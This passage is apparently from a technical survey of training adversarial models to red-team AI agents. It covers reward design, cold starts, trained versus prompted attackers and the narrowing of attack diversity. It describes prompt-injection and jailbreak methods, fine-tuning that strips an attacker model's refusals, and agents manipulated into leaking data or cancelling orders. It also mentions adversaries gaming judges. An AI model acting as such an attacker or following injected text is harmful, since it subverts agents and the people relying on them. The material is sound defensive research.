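Evo-Attacker also shows how to train an adversary that acts more than once. The outcome is known only at the end of a run, and it doesn't show which altered result caused the failure. Yan and colleagues give every step the adversary takes in a run the same final reward, then compare eight complete runs of the same task. A useless alteration gets credit whenever it appears in a run where the agent failed for another reason. Over many groups of eight runs, useful alterations should appear more often in the runs where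 the agent failed, but learning this way takes more runs than scoring one output at a time.

The size of the penalty also matters. GPT-Red gives an invalid attack a reward of 0, the same as a valid attack that does nothing. Hashmi and colleagues give a malformed proposal −1, and Liu and colleagues give an invalid question −0.1. Suppose no attack works yet, and the adversary writes three valid but harmless outputs and one invalid one. If all four earn 0, the adversary learns nothing from them. If the invalid one earns −1, the advantages are about 0.58 for each harmless output and −1.73 for the invalid one, so the adversary at least learns to write output that looks like a calendar tool's.

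### Failures that would have happened anyway

Agents sometimes fail even when the tool output is correct. Suppose the agent orders the wrong taxi in one run out of four when the calendar is correct. A raw failure reward would then give the adversary an average reward of 0.25 for returning the correct time. If the agent's failures varied by chance between the outputs in a group, the adversary would learn from those random differences.

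AdvSim2Real prevents most of this with a reward that Hashmi and colleagues call a success flip. The agent is a 4-billion-parameter model that fills in web forms on simulated pages. To train the adversary, the code first finds tasks that the agent completes at least half of the time. The agent then attempts each of these tasks several more times without the adversary, and the code saves the runs.

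The adversary sees only the user's goal and the first page. Along with the instruction and the step at which to plant it, the adversary names a phrase that should then be visible. The code goes back to that step in each saved run, has the simulator add the instruction, and lets the agent carry on. The judge then decides whether the agent completed the task. Leaving out a deduction for proposals that closely resemble each other, the reward is

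$$R = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} c_i\, b_i\, v_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} c_i}.$$

Here $K$ is the number of saved runs, $c_i$ is 1 if run $i$ succeeded without the injection, $b_i$ is 1 if it failed with the injection, and $v_i$ is 1 if the planted text appeared on the page. The last three are 0 otherwise. In the taxi example, the three successful runs still succeed with the correct time, so its reward falls from 0.25 to 0.

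The agent can still fail the second time by chance, because the two versions of a run share their early steps but the model servers don't reproduce the same random choices afterwards. When Hashmi and colleagues later compared runs with and without an adversary, the agent failed without the adversary but succeeded with it in 5.5% of the pairs. An injection is unlikely to have helped the agent that often, so the figure gives a rough idea of the noise.

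A success flip shows that the agent could do the task before the injection, but not that the task was still possible afterwards. Locking the account would turn every successful run into a failure and earn the full reward of 1. The check on $v_i$ wouldn't prevent this, because it looks only for the planted text and a recognisable page, not for whether the form's buttons are still there. Similar failures do occur. In 13.4% of the flips from success to failure, the agent took the same actions both times and only its closing message differed. In some of these cases, the simulator responded to the agent's click on the submit button with a notice that the submission was blocked, and the agent reported it.

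### Aiming for half

A developer can also reward the adversary for making the agent fail sometimes. If $p$ is the agent's success rate, the reward is

$$q(p) = 1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|,$$

which is 1 when the agent succeeds half of the time and 0 when it always succeeds or always fails. The four calendar outputs have success rates of 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0, so they earn 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Their advantages are −1, 1, 1 and −1. The locked account does as badly as the correct time, with no validity check at all.

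The formula comes from R-Zero, a system in which one model writes questions for another. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) adopts it and measures $p$ as the share of the solver's answers that match the solver's most common answer, which requires no answer key. Hashmi and colleagues use the judged success rate instead. They apply the formula to a separate model that writes the tasks, while the adversary is rewarded for success flips. Liu and colleagues use a bell-shaped curve with the same peak, but the reward falls more slowly near it. For example, the reward for a question that the solver gets right in two of eight attempts is about 0.82, compared with 0.5 under the formula above.

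Aiming for a success rate of one half helps because an agent in training needs mixed results. If it always fails at a task, every attempt gets the same reward, and GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. *GenEnv* shows that, under some assumptions, the strength of the agent's learning signal is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate. This is largest when $p$ is one half. Wang and colleagues get a similar benefit by giving more weight to tasks on which the agent's results vary.

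But the reward excludes useful findings along with impossible tasks. If the agent falls for the plain 10:00 every time, even though it could read the email, the developer would surely want to know, yet the formula gives that trap no reward. A few attempts aren't enough to distinguish such a trap from an impossible task, either. If an agent has a 10% chance of completing a task, it will fail six out of six attempts 53% of the time.

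A success rate of one half also doesn't prove that a task is fair. A calendar might list the budget meeting twice, at 10:00 and at 14:00, with nothing anywhere to show which entry is current. An agent that can't ask the user has to guess, and it will be right about half of the time. The adversary then earns the maximum reward for a task that tests only luck. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) argues more generally that a sufficiently capable task-writer has several strategies that benefit it while teaching the solver nothing useful.

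The choice depends on what the developer wants from the adversary. Success flips with a strict validity check seem best for finding weaknesses, since the most valuable result is a trap that always makes the agent fail a solvable task. A target success rate near one half makes more sense for producing practice material, although it still needs a validity check to exclude tasks that the agent passes or fails by chance.

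### The cold start

With any of these rewards, training can stall at the start because an untrained adversary may never make the agent fail. Every output then earns the same reward, so every advantage is zero and training doesn't change the adversary.

Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, call a group informative if it contains at least one success and one failure for the adversary. If each output succeeds with probability $s$, a group of $G$ outputs is informative with probability

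$$1 - (1-s)^G - s^G.$$

For a group of 16, that is 97% when $s$ is 0.2, 15% when $s$ is 0.01, and 1.6% when $s$ is 0.001. In the last case, about 63 of every 64 groups are wasted, and each group takes 16 runs of the agent.

Strong agents push $s$ close to zero. Yin and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter adversary directly against two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Luna and the more robust GPT-5.6-Terra. In ten tries at each of 560 test cases on AgentDyn, a prompt-injection benchmark, the trained adversary never succeeded against either model. Tool faults probably suffer less from this problem. A fault such as an outdated meeting time can work without persuading the agent of anything, so an untrained emulator may well find a few effective faults by chance.

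An adversary model with ordinary safety training may refuse to write attacks at all. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) describes a 9-billion-parameter model that refused 91.8% of harmful requests. A short round of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, cut the refusal rate to 1.6% while barely changing the model's behaviour on harmless requests. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues tested models whose safety training others had removed, and found that they didn't automatically make good adversaries.

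An adversary that writes large parts of the environment can also fail by producing incoherent tasks. Wang and colleagues say that their untrained adversary could not reliably write valid ones. They had a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, turn about 10,000 ordinary tool-use tasks into adversarial ones, then trained the adversary to imitate these along with about 10,000 harmless tasks. The adversary can learn from every example this way, even if none of its own attacks have succeeded. The risk is that it starts out with the habits of the model that wrote the examples.

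Another remedy is to begin with an easier opponent. Yin and colleagues trained their adversary against a series of increasingly robust models, starting each stage with the weights from the previous one. The table shows the share of AgentDyn test cases in which at least one of ten attempts succeeded.

| Models the adversary trained against, in order | Tested on GPT-5.6-Luna | Tested on GPT-5.6-Terra |
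|---|---|---|
| The tested model only | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Luna | 1.4% | – |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna | 87.5% | – |
| GPT-5-nano, Terra | – | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | 93.8% | 45.0% |

The result depended almost entirely on the choice of intermediate model. The adversary did well against GPT-4o-mini, but Luna blocked almost everything it had learned there, so the second stage began with another cold start. Yin and colleagues therefore recommend a quick test of the frozen adversary against the next model before each stage, and going ahead only if it succeeds at least occasionally. GPT-Red probably also benefits from having early successes to learn from. It started from GPT-5.5, which is far stronger than a 4B model, and trained against a range of earlier OpenAI models, some of which must have been fairly easy to fool.

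A developer who has only one agent to test may not have a suitable series of weaker ones, but can instead use a denser reward, which gives partial credit before the first real success. *Learning to Inject* (2026) bases the reward on both whether an attack worked and how it compares with the best one found so far. Bullwinkel and colleagues have a judge score the target's response from 0 to 1, and they score the adversary's own text separately on points such as whether it is coherent and follows the assigned strategy. An emulator could similarly earn partial credit if the agent hesitated over the calendar record or took a first step towards the wrong booking.

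Partial credit depends on a judge's opinion, and an adversary can learn to satisfy the judge without making the agent more likely to fail, much as the Qwen Team's emulator learned to praise itself. It is therefore safest to use partial credit to get training started, then give real failures more weight as they become common.

*PISmith* changes the training algorithm but keeps the reward the same. When successes are rare, it encourages the adversary to vary its wording more and gives the few successes extra weight. Yin and colleagues report that against GPT-5-nano, single attempts succeeded 95% of the time after training with *PISmith* and 11% after training with plain GRPO. Yet *PISmith* made no progress when they applied it directly to Luna and Terra. The extra weight has no effect when there are no successes to apply it to.

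## Does a trained adversary find more failures than a prompted one?

Training usually makes a model much better at finding failures, but a far stronger model that is only prompted can still find more failures than a small trained one.

The answer also depends on how the developer counts failures. Most experiments report the attack success rate, which rises by the same amount whether an adversary repeats one trick a thousand times or finds a thousand different weaknesses.

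### The first comparison

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022) made the first comparison between trained and prompted adversaries. The goal was to find questions that would make a chatbot reply offensively. The chatbot was Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, given a handwritten prompt. A second copy of Gopher wrote the questions, and a smaller classifier judged the replies. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because the chatbot had no tools and few safeguards.

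They produced questions in four ways. The simplest was a zero-shot prompt that began a list of questions to ask someone and left Gopher to continue it. A few-shot prompt added five of the resulting questions, favouring those that had drawn offensive replies. For supervised learning, they fine-tuned Gopher on the zero-shot questions that had drawn such replies. Finally, they trained this model further by reinforcement learning, using the offensiveness of the reply as the reward and trying three strengths of KL penalty.

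Self-BLEU, in the last column, measures how much of a question's wording also appears in the other questions, so a higher score means less variety.

| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | 3.7% | 42.3 |
| Few-shot prompt | 7.7% | 44.3 |
| Supervised learning | 8.7% | 49.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, strong KL penalty | 13.9% | 51.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, medium KL penalty | 27.7% | 79.3 |
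| Reinforcement learning, weak KL penalty | 42.3% | 84.4 |
| Paid human adversaries | 11.7% | 48.5 |

With the weak penalty, the trained model succeeded about eleven times as often as the zero-shot prompt. But 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", so most of its successes were versions of a single discovery. The zero-shot prompt had a low success rate but still found 18,444 failures, because Perez and colleagues generated half a million questions with it. Generating that many questions works for a chatbot that answers in a few lines, but the approach is less attractive for an agent, which may take a dozen steps to fail.

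Prompting could also do better than the table shows. Perez and colleagues repeated the few-shot method with a 7-billion-parameter version of Gopher, choosing the examples almost entirely from the most successful questions. This time 13.4% of replies were offensive, about the same as for reinforcement learning with the strong penalty, and the questions were far more varied, with a Self-BLEU of 33.7. However, 36% of the questions were themselves offensive, which makes an offensive reply less surprising.

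*No Offense Taken* (2023) repeated the experiment with GPT-2 Large, a much smaller model, and found that the benefit of training depended heavily on the starting point. Reinforcement learning raised the share of offensive replies only from 3.7% to 4.2% when it started from a model fine-tuned on zero-shot questions, while a few-shot prompt reached 14.7% without any training. When it started from a model fine-tuned on few-shot questions, reinforcement learning raised the share from 42.1% to 68.9%. The weaker starting model had the same cold-start problem as later adversaries.

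### The same model before and after training

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran a better-controlled test, giving the same adversary models the same instructions before and after training. The adversaries tried to get GPT-4.1 to answer harmful requests in a chat. The table shows how often they succeeded on HarmBench, a standard set of such requests. In the multi-turn versions, the adversary could send up to five messages and read each reply before writing the next.

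| Adversary | Prompted | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, one message | 29.0% | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multi-turn | 37.0% | 84.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, one message | 33.0% | 79.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, multi-turn | 60.0% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, one message after reasoning | 0.5% | 71.0% |

The best adversary gained 31.0 points from training, and the others gained more. The trained 14B multi-turn adversary also succeeded on 82.0% to 88.5% of the requests against three smaller open models that were not used in its training.

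Some of these gains could come from removing a model's restraint. The prompted Qwen3.5-9B almost never succeeded because its safety training made it hold back, so most of its 70-point gain may come from removing that restraint. But Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests of uncensored models show that this is not enough. An uncensored Qwen2.5-14B succeeded on 55.0% of the requests in the multi-turn setting, slightly fewer than the ordinary version's 60.0%. An uncensored GPT-4o succeeded on 11.5%, or 35.5% when it followed a published multi-turn strategy. Training must therefore have taught the Qwen2.5 adversaries something about how to make GPT-4.1 fail.

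These were chat attacks, but *PISmith* reports a similar gap on InjecAgent, a benchmark that puts injections in tool outputs. It compares a trained 4B adversary with three prompted methods that repeatedly rewrite the injection for each test case. Against GPT-4o-mini, the best prompted method succeeded 40% of the time and the trained adversary 99%. Against GPT-5-nano, the success rates were 18% and 95%.

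The results depended heavily on the training algorithm, though. An adversary trained with plain GRPO roughly matched the best prompted method on InjecAgent. It did worse than the prompted methods on a broader set of 13 benchmarks, where the target was an 8B model that its developers had trained to resist injections. Single attempts on those benchmarks succeeded 5% of the time after plain GRPO, 11% to 21% with the prompted methods, and 87% with *PISmith*'s changes to the algorithm. A developer who tries plain GRPO against a well-defended agent could easily conclude that training an adversary doesn't help.

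### GPT-Red

GPT-Red is by far the largest test of a trained adversary. OpenAI trained it with about as much computing power as it uses to train a production model with reinforcement learning.

Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red to attack through text in tool responses and files. In other tasks, it alters part of a screenshot or plays a chat user who tries to override the developer's instructions or get forbidden help. GPT-Red receives a goal for each task, such as making the agent leak simulated private data. It drafts and tests its attacks from a terminal, where it can also write code to generate variations. Its training also includes some of OpenAI's ordinary tasks so that it keeps its general abilities.

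Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with other adversaries on scenarios from a public competition held in late 2025. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 people made over 271,000 attempts to inject instructions into 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. Wallace and colleagues removed the human-written attacks from the scenarios and had each adversary write new ones against GPT-5.1. GPT-Red had not trained on any of the scenarios.

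A prompted GPT-5.5 that couldn't test its drafts did about as well as the human competitors. The same model did much better with the testing tool, and GPT-Red did better still. According to OpenAI's shorter account, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for people. GPT-Red also had a higher success rate than GPT-5.5 when both had run the same number of tests, and it tended to run more.

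The comparison with GPT-5.5 is good evidence for training, because GPT-Red began as the same model. The comparison with people is harder to interpret. Success rates in the competition ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, depending on the model, so the 13% was probably counted differently. Wallace and colleagues point out that people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would never generate.

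A second experiment suggests that training helps more on harder tasks. GPT-Red and a prompted GPT-5.5 each tried to steal data from a coding agent running on GPT-5.4 mini, in ten tasks that were new to GPT-Red. Both adversaries had the same tools, could choose which task to attack next, and could apply what they learned on one task to others. Each made three separate runs. On the easier tasks, they made similar progress for the same amount of text generated. GPT-5.5 then stalled, while GPT-Red succeeded on some of the harder ones.

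Ten tasks is a small sample, but the result is plausible. If an agent still has obvious weaknesses, a good prompted model will find them, and training an adversary adds little. Training becomes useful once the developer has fixed those weaknesses and the prompted model no longer finds new ones.

GPT-Red also attacked a live agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. The test shows that GPT-Red's attacks can work outside a simulator, but it had no prompted adversary for comparison.

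### When a prompted model did better

AdvSim2Real produced the opposite result. Hashmi and colleagues tested their 4B web agent on 150 form-filling tasks in a simulator, where an adversary could plant one instruction per run. Three of the adversaries were successive versions of a 4B model trained for that role. The fourth was Kimi-K3, a frontier model that received the same prompt but wasn't trained for the role.

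The untrained agent completed 74.89% of the tasks without an adversary, 48.07% on average against the trained adversaries, and 23.00% against Kimi-K3, the prompted adversary. Kimi-K3 therefore lowered the completion rate by almost twice as much as the trained adversaries did, even though Hashmi and colleagues had switched off its extended reasoning and limited each of its replies to 256 tokens.

They then measured how much the agent improved with training. In the first stage, it practised on ordinary tasks without an adversary. In the second, the agent and the 4B adversary took turns training for three rounds.

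| Agent | No adversary | Trained adversaries, average | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.89% | 48.07% | 23.00% |
| After ordinary practice | 79.33% | 54.34% | – |
| After adversarial round 1 | 77.33% | 53.70% | 29.67% |
| After adversarial round 2 | 78.00% | 56.44% | 30.33% |
| After adversarial round 3 | 81.33% | 57.48% | 30.72% |

The agent gained 9.41 points against the trained adversaries and 7.72 against Kimi-K3, so its progress was not limited to the adversaries it had trained with. Two thirds of the gain against the trained adversaries came from ordinary practice, before the agent had seen any injections, so much of its progress may have had little to do with attacks. Hashmi and colleagues didn't test the agent against Kimi-K3 at that point, so it is unclear how much of the 7.72 points came from the agent getting better at filling in forms.

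An agent trained only in the adversarial rounds, without the ordinary practice, scored 57.04% against the trained adversaries, almost the same as an agent given the full procedure, but it completed only 76.67% of the tasks when there was no adversary. An untrained 9B model from the same family scored 56.96% against the trained adversaries, so the training improved the agent's score about as much as doubling its size.

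Adversarial rounds that followed ordinary practice added 5.78 points against the first version of the adversary but only 1.11 against the last. But the differences between versions are noisy, and Hashmi and colleagues trained the whole system only once.

All of these figures depend on a simulated web page and grading by a language model. The gains from practice without an adversary also appeared in a real browser, where a program checked the submitted forms and the agent's success rate rose from 25.56% to 44.44%. Hashmi and colleagues didn't test the later agents or any attacks in the browser.

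### Why did Kimi-K3 win?

Kimi-K3 attacked more often than the three trained adversaries, requesting an injection in 95% to 98% of runs, compared with 81.0%, 66.5% and 78.6%. But this explains only a small part of its 25-point lead. In runs where the trained adversaries requested an injection, the untrained agent completed 41.75% of the tasks, about 6 points lower than across all runs against them.

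The adversaries differed more in how often their planted text survived the simulator's rewriting. The phrase Kimi-K3 requested appeared in 72% to 81% of runs, while the phrases the trained adversaries requested appeared in fewer than 0.5%. The trained adversaries' requests still lowered completion, which across all versions of the agent was between 41.0% and 54.1% in runs with a request and above 73% in runs without one. The agent evidently met something disruptive, but rarely the exact text requested.

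The trained adversaries may have struggled because the test differed from their training. They had learned to plan an injection in advance, but in the test they saw each page and the agent's next action, then decided whether to inject or wait. A frontier model can usually follow unfamiliar instructions like these, but a small model trained on another version of the task may not adapt as well. Timing probably made little difference, since the trained adversaries and Kimi-K3 both typically made their request on the second or third turn.

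Other evidence suggests that reacting to replies helps, but not enough to explain such a large gap. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their trained 14B adversary with SEMA, an earlier method that uses the same base model but writes all its messages before seeing a reply. On HarmBench, their adversary succeeded on 91.0% of requests and SEMA on 84.5%. On AdvBench, which supplied the training requests for both methods, SEMA was slightly ahead, at 92.5% to 90.0%. Planning every message in advance seems to work well on familiar requests and less well on new ones.

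Stronger models may also make better use of what they see. When Bullwinkel and colleagues let their prompted adversaries send follow-up messages, the 7B model's success rate rose by 8 points and the 14B model's by 27. Kimi-K3 is far more capable than either, so it may have gained a lot from seeing each page.

Query access lets an adversary test drafts on the agent before submitting one. None of the adversaries had it during the test, so it can't explain Kimi-K3's lead, but it matters a great deal in other comparisons. The adversary in *IterInject* (2026) revises its injection in response to feedback. Of its 635 successes against four models, 616 came only after it revised its first attempt. Its successes took an average of 6.2 attempts against the most resistant model and 1.6 against the least resistant. Wallace and colleagues found that a prompted adversary succeeded more often when each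 draft built on the results of earlier ones than when it made the same number of independent attempts.

A trained adversary has had thousands of attempts before anyone tests it. Comparing it with a prompted adversary that gets one attempt therefore mixes the advantage of a better policy with that of more practice against agents. GPT-Red's lead over GPT-5.5 is convincing because it persisted when both had run the same number of tests.

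Part of Kimi-K3's lead may not be real. Some tasks may have become impossible after an injection, and Hashmi and colleagues' judge reads the same pages as the agent, so a planted notice could also influence the verdict. Against Kimi-K3, the untrained agent used up its twelve actions without sending a final message in 28.3% of runs. The agent may have been badly confused, or the form may have stopped working. The trained agents ran out of actions about half as often, so confusion probably explains a good part of those runs.

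The most likely explanation for the rest is that Kimi-K3 is a much better model. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of prompted adversaries and chat models, after removing the adversaries' safety training so that refusals wouldn't distort the results. An adversary's average success rate rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Success fell sharply once the target scored higher than the adversary. In AdvSim2Real, the trained adversaries started from the same 4B model as the agent, while Kimi-K3 was much more capable than that model, so its large advantage fits this pattern.

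A larger adversary did not always find more failures. The 7B version of Gopher drew offensive replies with 4.3% of its zero-shot questions, slightly more than the 280B version's 3.7%, but the target chatbot was so poorly protected that an adversary needed hardly any skill.

Training can also make up for a lack of general ability. Bullwinkel and colleagues' trained 7B adversary succeeded against GPT-4.1 far more often than the prompted 14B model did. *PISmith*'s 4B adversary nearly always beat GPT-5-nano on InjecAgent. The adversary in AdvSim2Real may have needed more training, or training on the version of the task that it later faced. Hashmi and colleagues didn't test it before training, so its total improvement is unknown. Each of its three versions was stronger than the last, holding the untrained agent to 51.11%, 48.00% and 45.11%. At about 3 points per round, it would have needed more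 than seven further rounds to match Kimi-K3.

A developer who trains a small adversary should therefore also test the agent against the strongest prompted model available. Hashmi and colleagues found that the final agent completed 57% of its tasks when attacked by their own adversaries, but only 31% when attacked by Kimi-K3.

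## Why does training narrow the adversary to a few kinds of failure?

A failure reward gives an adversary no extra credit for finding a new way to make the agent fail. The adversary can therefore score well by repeating one good trap, even if that trap isn't much better than the alternatives. For example, 78% of the trained Gopher model's questions contained the same word.

### How a small advantage grows

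Suppose the agent looks up the budget meeting, and the adversary can return either an outdated time or an outdated address. The agent fails in 60% of runs with the outdated time and 50% with the outdated address. An email in the inbox gives the correct time and address, so both faults are fair tests. Before training, the adversary is equally likely to write either one.

With a KL penalty, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

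$$\sum_y \pi(y)R(y) - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)},$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability of writing output $y$ and $R(y)$ is its average reward, here 0.6 or 0.5. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the answer. The probabilities must sum to 1, so the derivation adds a term $\lambda\big(\sum_y \pi(y) - 1\big)$ and sets the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero:

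$$R(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives the optimal policy, and dividing one output's probability by another's gives their ratio:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}, \qquad \frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\; e^{(R(y_1)-R(y_2))/\beta}.$$

The ratio of outdated times to outdated addresses grows exponentially with the difference in reward divided by the penalty weight $\beta$, which is usually small. At $\beta = 0.1$, which Bullwinkel and colleagues used for their adversary, the ratio is $e^1$, or about 2.7, so 73% of the outputs give the outdated time and 27% give the outdated address. At $\beta = 0.005$, which Tava used, the ratio is $e^{20}$, or about 485 million to one. With no penalty, the best policy is to write the outdated time every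 time.

The 485 million figure should not be taken literally, because the formula describes the best possible policy against an agent that never changes. It also assumes that the model can set the probability of each output separately and trains until it stops improving, whereas real runs stop much sooner.

GRPO also optimizes a slightly different objective. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) derives the policy that GRPO would settle on without clipping. GRPO's penalty acts like a KL divergence taken in the opposite direction from the usual one, so it grows large when the policy stops producing an output altogether. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards changes how much weight the penalty has. The table applies both results to the two calendar faults, assuming large groups and a reward of 1 or 0 from a single run of the agent.

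| KL weight $\beta$ | Time and address under the formula above | Time and address under GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73% and 27% | 81% and 19% |
| 0.04 | 92% and 8% | 91% and 9% |
| 0.005 | Almost 100% and almost 0% | 99% and 1% |

So under GRPO the weaker fault survives, but only just.

Running the agent many times on each output makes this worse. The rewards are then close to 0.6 and 0.5, and if these are the only two outputs in the group, GRPO treats the small gap between them like a large one. Even at $\beta = 0.1$, the outdated time would then make up more than 99% of the outputs. Harmless outputs in the same group would widen the spread of rewards and weaken the effect.

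### Equally good attacks can disappear too

If both faults worked equally well, the exponent would be zero and the optimal policy would keep their starting ratio. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) points out that this preserves any bias in the starting model. If that model wrote twenty outdated times for every outdated address, the optimal policy would too, and lowering $\beta$ would not change the ratio.

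*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) studies the case where each output either always succeeds or always fails. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the ideal optimum becomes the starting model with its failures removed and the variety of its successes preserved. In theory, then, an adversary could succeed every time without losing any kind of successful attack.

A real model usually can't represent this ideal. It has one set of weights for all its outputs and can't remove only the bad ones, so training can only select among imperfect policies. Dymetman gives a toy example with five possible outputs, three of which succeed. One policy succeeds 93% of the time and keeps its successes in the original proportions. Another succeeds 98% of the time but writes the same output in 88% of cases. With his numbers, the repetitive policy scores higher on the training objective once $\beta$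 drops below about 0.06, even though it gains only five points of success and loses nearly all of the variety.

The route that training takes matters as well. An adversary gets more practice at the outputs it already writes often, so they improve their lead. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive this for a simple model that chooses among a few outcomes and follows the average reward uphill. For outcomes $i$ and $j$ with probabilities $p$ and advantages $a$ (here just the reward minus the current average),

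$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j.$$

If two outcomes have equal, positive advantages, the more common one still increases its lead, because each advantage is weighted by the outcome's probability. Suppose the adversary starts by writing outdated times in 2% of its outputs, outdated addresses in 1% and harmless records in the rest, and that both faults work equally well. Under this equation, by the time harmless records have fallen to 5%, outdated times make up 91% of the outputs and outdated addresses 4%, so a ratio of two to one has grown to more than twenty to one.

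A KL penalty would eventually return the ratio to two to one, but a weak penalty would do so slowly. Sinha and colleagues also trained a policy with GRPO on a grid with four equally rewarding regions. The policy put most of its probability on one region, even though training included a bonus for exploration.

These results give two separate reasons to expect narrowing. The objective rewards whatever works slightly better, and the learning process reinforces what the adversary already does. The size of the effect in a large language model has to be measured, and it depends on how variety is defined.

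### What counts as a different attack?

The measures of diversity that take the least compute, such as Self-BLEU, compare wording. They detect copied text but miss paraphrases, so an adversary that rewords the same trick every time appears varied.

Embedding distance tries to compare meaning instead. A separate model, the encoder, turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that similar texts get similar lists. The distance between two attacks is then 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their lists. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, built a measure called attack diversity retention (ADR) on this:

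$$\mathrm{ADR}(u) = \frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}.$$

Here $d_b(u)$ is the average distance between the adversary's attacks for task $b$ after $u$ updates. An untrained adversary scores 1 by definition, and a score of 0.75 means that the attacks have lost a quarter of their original spread. A related measure counts near-duplicates, which are attacks whose similarity exceeds a cutoff that Tava set at 0.95. Two attacks built on the same template can easily fall below that cutoff and go uncounted.

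Similarity between embeddings may have little to do with how attacks work. Tava found that longer attacks had more similar embeddings even before training, so an adversary that merely becomes wordier appears to lose variety. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) warns that spread-out embeddings don't guarantee different styles of attack or different kinds of harm. The problem is probably worse for tool faults, because two calendar records that differ only in "10:00" and "14:00" are almost identical as text, even though one is correct and the other is a planted error.

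A third approach is to sort attacks into named strategies and measure how evenly the attacks are spread across them. If strategy $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of the attacks, the entropy is $H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$, and $2^H$ is the effective number of strategies. This number is 4 for four equally common strategies and barely above 1 for one strategy with a few rare exceptions. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) used a list of 35 tactics and found an effective number of 1.9 for an adversary that trained alone and 4.6 for one that trained together with its target.

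*ASPIRE* (2026) labels each confirmed attack on a tool-using agent by the harm it caused, the method and the location of the hostile text, such as an email body or a file. This scheme would suit an emulator quite well. *ASPIRE* also reports the Gini–Simpson index, $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, which depends mainly on the most common categories, so a few rare successes can't make a repetitive adversary look varied.

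Labels also miss strategies that aren't on the list, and they don't distinguish a thousand near-copies from a thousand different ideas within the same category. No single measure is enough, and in practice the measures often disagree.

### One story, many phrasings

Bullwinkel and colleagues observed this narrowing in AdvGRPO, their method for training adversaries against chat models. After 200 steps, an adversary trained against GPT-4.1 succeeded in 83.9% of its attempts. But in the samples they read, almost all the attacks presented the request as part of a work of fiction, usually in the same genre, and differed mainly in phrasing.

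They attribute the narrowing to the reward. GRPO reinforces whichever framing reliably works and offers no extra reward for finding another. Two methods for making the adversary's word choice less predictable did not bring back different strategies, so the narrowing doesn't seem to be only in the wording.

This happened at a KL weight of 0.1, which looks fairly safe in the table above only because the table uses a ten-point difference between attacks. If one framing works 80% of the time and another 40%, the formula gives $e^4$, or about 55 to 1, at the same weight, so strong differences between framings would be enough to explain the result.

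Bullwinkel and colleagues compared three trained adversaries but no untrained one, so their results don't measure how much variety training removed. The evidence that training narrows the adversary comes mainly from reading the samples, and partly from the falling entropy of the adversary's word choices.

### Narrowing over 24 updates

Tava measured this narrowing directly in November 2026. He set a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 adversary against Phi-4-mini, a small chat model, in three runs of twelve rounds each. In each round, the adversary trained twice and the target once. Before every update, the adversary wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests and received a reward of 1 for each successful attack and 0 otherwise. Tava then had it write eight attacks for each of 26 other requests and computed ADR on those.

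| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after 24 updates | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| First attack succeeds, before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| First attack succeeds, after 24 updates | 85% | 58% | 77% |
| Near-duplicates, before training | 4.5% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Near-duplicates, after 24 updates | 21.2% | 19.2% | 13.0% |

Tava measured these successes against the original, untrained target, so the gains come from the adversary itself. It became far better at making the target fail, but the variety of failures it found fell by well over a third.

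The decline wasn't steady. In run 1, ADR jumped to 1.41 after the first update and stayed above 1 for eight updates. In run 2, it reached 1.66 after the second update. A developer who checked only the early updates would have concluded that training made the adversary more varied. Those updates may have disrupted the model's usual outputs before training had found any that reliably earned reward, though Tava didn't test this.

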